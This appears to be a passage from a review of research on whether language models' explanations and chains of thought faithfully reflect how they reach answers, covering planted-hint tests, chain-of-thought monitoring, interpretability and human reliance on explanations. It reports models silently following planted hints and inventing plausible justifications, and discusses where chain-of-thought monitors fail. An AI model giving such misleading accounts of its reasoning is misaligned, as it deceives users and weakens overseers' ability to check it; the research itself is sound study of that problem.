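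The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's count and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth, although Young writes that the models' relative rankings remain stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of admission and possible updates to the model, so the two figures don't show that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers.

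Some of the missing admissions may not be failures. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and any added text can change the answer when the decision is close. If 6% of answers would have changed whatever the added sentence said, and those changes were spread evenly over the other three options, 2% of runs would land on the hinted option by chance. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, so nearly a fifth of those changes would have nothing to do with the hint's content, and an accurate explanation would not cite it. Researchers could estimate this share by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

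Even when the hint did cause the switch, an explanation that omits it may still give accurate reasons. The professor's name may lead the model to examine C more closely and find an argument that decides its answer. The explanation then includes the argument but not what prompted the search for it. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Omitting a cue therefore shows at most that an explanation is incomplete, not that the reasons it gives are false.

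If a reader knows that a prompt contained a hint, an explanation that omits it can be evidence that the hint didn't sway the answer, but how strong that evidence is depends on the model. Suppose the hint sways 30 of 100 answers, and the model never mentions a hint that it ignores. If the model mentions hints that sway it as often as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale does, its explanations omit the hint for 3 of the 30 swayed answers and all 70 of the others, so only about 4% of the explanations that omit the hint belong to swayed answers. At Seed-1.6-Flash's rate, the figure is 18 out of 88, or about 20%. These percentages would be higher if the model also tended to mention hints it rejects. Young examined only answers that followed the hint, so the study doesn't show how often that happens.

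### What reaches the user

Many products show users only the final answer, with the chain of thought hidden or summarised. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, uses the same experiment to compare the two texts, searching each for words associated with the hint. This analysis covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention the hint |
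|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Chain of thought does not mention the hint** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In 55.4% of these cases, the hint appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer. Of the 9,222 cases where it appears in the chain of thought, it is missing from the answer in 63%. In 11.8% of all cases, it appears in neither, so even a checker who reads the chain of thought would find no trace of it.

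These omissions are less sinister than they may sound, because most of the answers Young examined from the least open models were a single letter. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one option. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. It then noted that the answer key listed C, and answered only "C". That answer doesn't tell the user why the model chose C, but it doesn't give her a false reason either.

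Other answers do give invented reasons. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its final answer was instead the hinted option D, that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. The reason given was that they pass more urine, which is therefore more dilute and contains fewer minerals. This explanation did not appear in the chain of thought. It sounds like something from a textbook, so a patient would be unlikely to realise that the answer was chosen on other grounds. Young read just over 60 cases closely and does not estimate how common such inventions are.

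The word search misses paraphrases, such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". It can also produce false matches, because its list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can occur in reasoning about almost anything. Chains of thought are much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain one of these words by accident, which may exaggerate the difference between the two.

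Some models mention the hint in their answers far more often than others. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it, although 93% of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer in 19.6% of cases. Mentioning the hint does not make a model harder to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that mentioned it more often, yet it followed the professor on 328 of 498 questions. But a user who reads that the model deferred to a professor can discount the answer if she doubts that the professor exists.

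### Cutting short or editing the chain of thought

A planted hint tests whether an explanation omits a cause. Researchers can test whether the reasons it does give had any effect by altering the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model works out how much of a deposit a landlord must return. It writes that the deposit was 900 and that the landlord may keep 250 for repairs, and it answers 650. A researcher changes the 250 to 350 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 550, it used the figure in the text. If it still answers 650, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the figure or may have noticed that 350 contradicts the question and silently corrected it.

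In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. Young reports that the answers' dependence on the text varied substantially from task to task.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared when a model settles on an answer with when its chain of thought shows that it has. They cut off the chain of thought at several points and made the model answer immediately. They also gave the same unfinished text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the first model had committed to an answer yet. If the model can already give its final answer while the text still reads as undecided, the text does not reflect how settled the answer is. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning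 performative.

On the easier MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 could often give its final answer from the start, long before Gemini could predict it from the text. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of the forced answers began close to chance and improved gradually, at about the same pace as the accuracy of Gemini's predictions. Boppana and colleagues measure performativity as the difference between the rates at which these two accuracies rise during the reasoning. A value near zero means they rise together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. The difference between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA Diamond.

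They also trained a small program to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, with broadly similar results. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the program predicted option B with over 90% confidence from the first step. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the program's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that two versions of the language differed.

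Boppana and colleagues found evidence that passages in which a model reconsiders or backtracks usually reflect real uncertainty rather than performance. Such passages made up about 2% of the steps in chains where the program was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% in other chains. They did not reliably coincide with a shift in the program's reading, however, so a reader can't use them to pinpoint when the model switched answers.

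A chain of thought written after the model has settled on an answer is poor evidence of what led to the answer, as is an opinion that Judge Hutcheson wrote after his hunch. When researchers cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning short on harder questions and forced an answer, the answers were better the more it had written, so the writing did contribute to the result. This doesn't show that the model used the sentences as a human reader would understand them. To find out, researchers would have to edit the contents of particular steps as well as cut the text short.

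Qing Lyu and colleagues (2023) built a system that translates a question into a computer program and runs it to get the answer, so the written steps necessarily produce the answer. This avoids part of the problem, but the translation may be wrong, and Young notes that the approach does not extend to open-ended questions that cannot be translated into a program.

### Predicting the model's other answers

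Planted hints may become less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are misled by them less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will say about similar cases, because it contains information about how the model decides.

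Suppose a model reads a description of a patient and predicts heart disease. An observer sees the description and the prediction, and has to guess what the model will say about a patient who is the same in every respect except age. The observer guesses once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the explanation says that age was decisive, the second guess should be better. Over many such pairs of patients, researchers can calculate the simulatability gain:

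simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 78 right with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. Since only 30 predictions were wrong to begin with, 8 points is a larger achievement than it would be for an observer who started at 50. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

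normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair generally differed in no more than two features. Most came from real records, which avoids the implausible patients that editing descriptions can create. Five other language models, acting as observers, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalisation.

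This is good evidence that explanations are not just decoration. It is weaker evidence that models know how they decide, because explanations written by other models worked nearly as well. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Family of the model that answered | Normalised gain with its own explanation | Normalised gain with another family's explanation |
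|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation did better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model that knew only the question and the answer could provide between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

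Some of the gain from explanations also comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict far too often that a small difference between two cases would change the answer. Without explanations, observers made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. With explanations, they made it in 12% to 20%. The two strongest observers made this mistake least often, and they gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

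The normalised gain differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers who read them made the wrong prediction.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the men and women switched places, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so a single reversal doesn't prove a preference for saving women. But in repeated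 runs of two other models, such inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

A high gain also does not show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a lender's model decides 90 of 100 applications by the applicant's debt ratio and the other 10 by religion, but its explanations mention only the ratio. Reading them might raise an observer's correct predictions from 70 to 90. That is a normalised gain of 67%, well above the average for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested, even though the explanations omit religion. A planted-hint test or a pair of applications that differ only in religion would be much more likely to reveal the omission.

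### When people make the predictions

The observers in that study were language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes/no questions. The participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed its answer to a variation, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". They made these predictions both without and with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

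The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. Each figure is based on 700 predictions, so the difference is about 14 correct predictions and could easily be due to chance. Yet the participants became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing the questions a second time.

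Hong and Roth write in their summary that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for language models, but their results for people are mixed. People's accuracy rose by 6 points on questions that added background facts, did not change on questions written by the language model Llama 3.3, and fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5.

Explanations helped participants predict GPT-4's answer to a new question when they stated a criterion that also applied to that question. For example, after reading that federal programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, one participant could work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they had not discussed. Some participants also relied on a plausible detail that did not determine GPT-4's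 answer, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Language models that made the same kind of predictions gained far more from the explanations than people did, on average about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On questions that both answered, a language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. The study is small and its questions are unlike those of Mayne and colleagues, but it gives reason to doubt that gains measured with language models carry over to human readers.

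### Matching the evidence to the claim

Suppose a university wants to use a model as a tutor. It would like to show students how the tutor reached its answers, and to catch any answers swayed by false appeals to authority. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* to argue that the two aims need different evidence. The first requires a faithful chain of thought, while the second requires only monitorability, which means that a given monitor can detect the problem more reliably than a simple baseline.

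In one study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered questions containing planted appeals to authority. For all 22 cases in a small test set, GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly identified whether the appeal had swayed the model. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and the model chose the hinted option in every swayed case, so the monitor could have done as well without reading the chain of thought. Its success doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that it helped the monitor.

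About 73% of the chains of thought that Li and colleagues examined mentioned the authority. Such mentions would count in a model's favour in a planted-hint test, but a model can mention a cue and still misdescribe its effect. For example, it might write that it gave a professor's view a little weight when that view had determined its answer. None of the seven methods Li and colleagues tried isolated the authority's influence inside the model, so they could not check whether the chains of thought described it correctly.

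A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In another experiment, three OpenAI models graded analyses of security flaws in computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They could see the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. For the same DeepSeek model, their majority verdict matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, they marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

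One analysis the graders accepted was that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The memory is actually sufficient, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Even a perfectly faithful record of the model's reasoning would have contained this mistake, so the graders needed to understand the code better to catch it.

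Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should publish a short statement of the evidence. In it, they would name the property claimed and the text examined, and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the tutor, the monitor's ability to detect swayed answers is supported, at least for cases like those tested. Nobody has tested whether the tutor's answers depend on its written reasoning, but cutting short or editing the chain of thought could test this. The link between the model's internal computation and the chain of thought is unsupported. The university could therefore use the monitor to flag suspicious answers, but it should not present the chain of thought to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answers.

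## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation

Before that university could tell students how its tutor reached an answer, somebody would have to compare what the network computed with what the tutor wrote. Researchers can examine a network more easily than a judge's brain because they can record every number in it and rerun it as often as they like, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

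### Finding a pattern and switching it off

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the last layer's list determines what the model writes next. A single artificial neuron is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list that correspond to one concept. For example, they can find a pattern for capital letters by recording the activations for a text in capitals and subtracting those for an ordinary text.

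Suppose a layer had only two activations, 10 and 5, and the pattern for capital letters was (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the pattern is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. To switch it off, a researcher subtracts 10 times the pattern, or (6, 8), from the activations, which leaves (4, −3). The strength is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. She then lets the model continue and checks whether its answer changes. This is a counterfactual test like the loan example, but it changes the model's activations instead of a fact in the application.

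Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first built a "replacement model" that imitates the original using 30 million patterns, called features, and labelled features by reading texts that activated them. They then traced which features drive which others to form a hypothesis, and tested it on the original model. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced a path from Dallas through Texas features to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento.

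### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same method produced the best-known example of a model misdescribing its own work. Haiku answered 36 + 59 correctly. Lindsey and colleagues then asked it how it had got 95, and it described the method that children learn at school:

| | What the researchers found | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| **Last digit** | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 |
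| **Size** | Something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The two paths in the middle column run in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by three, as it is here, and the result will still be correct.

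The model's explanation fully justifies its answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. It is only partly right about how the network got that answer. The network does combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the model's mistakes to be concentrated in sums that involve a carry. If the researchers are right, mistakes should instead come from rough estimates that are off by about five or more, whether or not the sum involves a carry.

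There is good evidence that the 6-and-9 feature does what its label suggests. It is also active where no sum is written out, such as in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Training adjusts the network to make the next token in a text more likely. After "36+59=", any internal method that yields 95 works. After a question about how somebody did a sum, the likely words are the ones that teachers and textbooks use, so the model learns to write that it carried the one. Training doesn't require this description to match the method. A model trained on judicial opinions could similarly learn to give the reasons judges give, whether or not they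 match how it reached its answer.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Similarly, moving nine places forward from 6 on a dial with ten positions ends at 5. This might be a different method from Haiku's or a different description of a similar one. Either way, a user could not assume that the findings about Haiku also hold for the model she is using.

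### Reports of injected concepts

A model that misdescribes its arithmetic might still be able to report other things about its internal state. Conversation alone cannot settle this, because models learn from texts in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted states whose content he knew:

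1. He recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words.
2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations.
3. He added the word's pattern to the activations and asked whether the model detected anything.
4. He counted a success only if the model coherently said yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before it first used the word.

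The last condition excludes a model that starts talking about oceans, notices this, and infers that someone injected "ocean". Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it agreeable.

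A correct report is much stronger evidence for an injection than a denial is against one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance of an injection. No false alarms in 100 trials suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%, so a correct report would raise the probability to at least about 87%. A denial would lower it only to 44%, if every failure were a plain denial. Some failures are not plain denials. When the pattern for "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

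Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model for its reasons. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its account of what it had meant to write drew on its earlier activations, which the addition example would not lead one to expect. This account was still wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

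Lindsey does not identify the mechanism and warns that it may be shallow and specialised. The model's descriptions of how an injected thought felt may be made up. Later experiments suggest that models detect an injected concept more reliably than they name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect that something was unusual without identifying it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

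The success rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when models answered in the assistant role they are trained to play. They also report that accurate background information about introspection raised one model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a document of this kind lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In all three models in that study, the signal of an injection weakened in the final layers, so a model can contain information about its state that does not reach its answer.

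### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training never compares a model's descriptions with its computations, developers could add training that does. This requires correct descriptions to train on, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took from existing interpretability tools in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer three kinds of question about the original: what a feature stands for, how replacing an activation changes the output, and how deleting part of the input changes it. For example, a question of the last kind could be whether the model would still answer B without the words "Hint: B", which a planted-hint test measures by rerunning the model.

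The trained copy's descriptions of features it had not seen in training scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the tools' labels. Reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained copy scored 40 even with the best of five attempts. Another language model did the scoring and agreed with people about 81% of the time.

The researchers also trained other models to explain the same target. Qwen3-8B scored 70 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. The gap was far wider on whole activations, where descriptions were scored by how well they predicted the model's activity. There the copy scored about 50, Llama 34 and Qwen 21. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations. But close relatives of the target did about as well as the copy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from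 the architecture, since a model already works in its own internal format while another model has to translate. This dispute matters less to a checker than whether the descriptions are accurate.

When a copy of a model is trained to explain the original, the accuracy of its explanations is hard to establish independently. The training labels are themselves a tool's interpretations, so a copy that learned them perfectly would also learn their mistakes. The copy is also a separate network, so its explanation of the original's loan decision would come from a trained interpreter of the original.

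Injected concepts avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows what she injected. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to name such concepts, including "volcano", which was not used in training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa achieved up to 95.5% detection and named 71.2% of new concepts correctly, with no false alarms. Their training also made the model worse at refusing requests. Models can therefore be trained to detect injected concepts, but reporting an injected concept is much simpler than reporting why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

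### What a model can put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic offered a possible explanation for why models can report some of their states and not others. Their paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small part of a model's activity that the model can report and reason with, and a much larger part that it uses but cannot report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between planning where to go shopping and adjusting one's posture without noticing.

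To find the reportable part, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the words that the model goes on to produce, averaged over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

token scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into tokens. A high score means the model is ready to use the word if the context calls for it. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few such word patterns can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of their variation.

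They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its choice by swapping one concept's pattern for another's. Swapping only the part inside the J-space brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern, which was much larger, did so in 5%.

The J-space also holds steps that the model never writes down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

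Other information the model uses stays outside the J-space. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, the model has to track how long each line is. It broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed that answer to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks.

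This may help explain the addition example, although Gurnee and colleagues did not test it. They saw 21, then 42, then 49 appear in the J-space of Opus 4.5 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A model might be able to report truthfully that it went through 21 and 42 but be unable to report how it added 4 and 17, so if asked, it could only describe the textbook method.

The J-space can also conflict with a justification. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 choices with no accepted answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model argued for that option. The word "BUT" was prominent in the J-space just after the forced choice, though the model voiced no objection. A reader who saw only the argument would not have known that the model had picked the other option when it answered freely.

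Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks will use it. Their method covers only concepts with a one-token name, and they cannot make sense of some of its readings. They do not call the method sufficient for monitoring, because a model might carry out a well-practised form of misconduct as automatically as it inserts line breaks.

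### Explanations from a second tool

Many lenders do not use language models, and their scoring systems cannot generate descriptions of how they work. A common solution is to fit a simple model that imitates the complex scoring system and present the simple model's rule as the explanation.

Suppose a lender's system refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, all because of their postcodes. Of these, 180 earn less than 3,000 a month, as do 20 of the applicants it approves. The rule "refuse anyone who earns less than 3,000" therefore agrees with the system in 960 cases, or 96%. A manager could use the rule to forecast next month's refusals, but it would mislead refused applicants about what to change, because the system refused them for their postcodes.

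Some tools reduce this problem by experimenting on the system. LIME, for example, creates many variations of one applicant's file, which serve as counterfactual tests. It runs the system on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula can still mislead when factors interact, and it cannot include a factor that the tool did not vary.

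In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call explanations "insincere-by-design" when they come from a simple model fitted afterwards to a system's decisions. The simple model did not make those decisions, so they argue that its rule does not reveal the actual reasons and that people cannot use it to plan or assign blame. They would prefer systems simple enough to read directly, and want lenders and hospitals to admit when such systems are less accurate.

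One reply to Babic and Cohen is that an approximation may still predict the original model's behavior. Haiku's replacement model is also an imitation, which its makers describe as incomplete and imperfect. They trust a finding more when it correctly predicts what happens after they suppress a feature in Haiku itself. Some of that agreement follows automatically from how they intervene, so they give most weight to effects on Haiku's output. The income rule would fail such a test if someone raised an applicant's income. Babic and Cohen's charge therefore holds against an imitation that nobody has tested on the changes its reader cares about, but it is weaker if the imitation has passed such a test and the lender calls it an approximation.

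### Trusting the interpreter

Such tests require expertise, access to the network and a good deal of judgment. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They treat attention, which moves information between tokens, as fixed and do not explain it. They also group features by hand and call the resulting diagrams subjective simplifications, so another team might draw them differently.

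A J-space reading is a list of plain words, but interpreting it still takes an expert. Suppose a refused loan applicant obtains a reading of her file and finds "religion" on the list. This would not establish that the system discriminated, because the list does not show how the concepts relate, and the model may have represented her religion without using it in the decision. Gurnee and colleagues found the word "Spanish" in the J-space whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. To learn whether "religion" affected the refusal, someone would have to make a similar swap in the lender's system.

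The applicant cannot make that comparison herself. If an analyst makes it and reports that religion played no part, she cannot check that report either, so she has to trust the analyst instead of the lender.

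## How readers respond to explanations

Like the refused applicant, most people who read an explanation cannot look inside the system, so they have to judge the text itself. Researchers can test whether reading an explanation helps by showing people outputs already known to be right or wrong. A useful explanation makes people accept more of the right outputs or reject more of the wrong ones. An explanation can also make people accept more right and wrong outputs alike, which may do harm.

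### Counting right and wrong advice separately

In the standard experiment, some people do a task alone, some see an AI's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. Researchers compare how often each group gets the right answer, separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

Suppose an AI sorts 50 reviews into positive and negative and gets 42 right. With invented figures, the average participant might do this well:

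| | AI is right (42 reviews) | AI is wrong (8 reviews) | All 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 40 correct | 5 correct | 45 correct |
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 41 correct | 4 correct | 45 correct |

In the example, the average is 90% with or without the explanation, but the explanation increases overreliance from three of the last eight reviews to four. Overreliance is researchers' term for accepting bad advice. The advice on those eight reviews is wrong, and there are only two possible answers, so anyone who misclassifies one has accepted the advice.

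With explanations, people also accept slightly more of the right recommendations, 98% instead of 95%. But the odds formula uses the ratio of the acceptance rate for right recommendations to the rate for wrong ones, which falls from about 2.5 to about 2. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a recommendation is right once people have read the explanations. The harm would show up in the average if the AI got worse. If it sorted only 60% of a new batch correctly and people accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, they would be right 82% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them.

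Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a rise in average accuracy can also be misleading. In an earlier study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its recommendations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone could tell good advice from bad.

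Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the passages that supported the AI's recommendation. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so participants read a reasonable case for whichever answer the AI recommended.

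On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to average accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

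The book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone could easily avoid most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, noticed these mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check claims with the help of either a search engine or a language model that gave a verdict and explained it. The crowdworkers relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that such explanations may not be a substitute for reading the passages a search retrieves.

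### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to help because they do not let readers verify the AI's recommendation. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes this verification possible, which usually means that checking the recommendation takes less effort than finding the answer unaided. For a single decision, they consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

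They compare their hypothesis with 29 published results. To meet the standard of success, a person with an AI must be more accurate than either of them alone.

| | Better than person or AI alone | Better, but also without explanations | Not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allows verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Explanation does not allow verification** | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allow verification, when the studies' results were already public. In a stronger test, other people would classify the explanations before the experiments took place.

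Simple arithmetic shows why verification is so valuable. Suppose a person can always tell from the explanation whether the AI is right, and solves the problem herself when it isn't. If the AI is right with probability a and she is right with probability h on the problems that it gets wrong, then:

combined accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

If someone who is right 80% of the time can check an AI's answers, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If she can't check them, she would be wise to ignore the AI.

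Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a route through it, and it answers yes and draws one. Checking whether the line crosses any walls is much quicker than searching the maze, and a mistake is easy to see. Fok and Weld cite a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did better with highlighted routes than either they or the AI did alone. Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation need not prove the answer completely, as long as it makes checking easy enough. For example, a line that covered 90% of the route would probably still help.

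As with the school timetable, checking a drawn route can show that there is a way through, but not that there is none. If the route runs into a wall, another may still exist, and if the AI says that there is no way through, there is no route to check.

The explanation also has to match the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI recommends the nearest one. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the shortest route to that exit won't help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will. Readers could then compare the lengths at a glance. They would still have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit, unless the AI supplied a further certificate, like the cover in the housing example.

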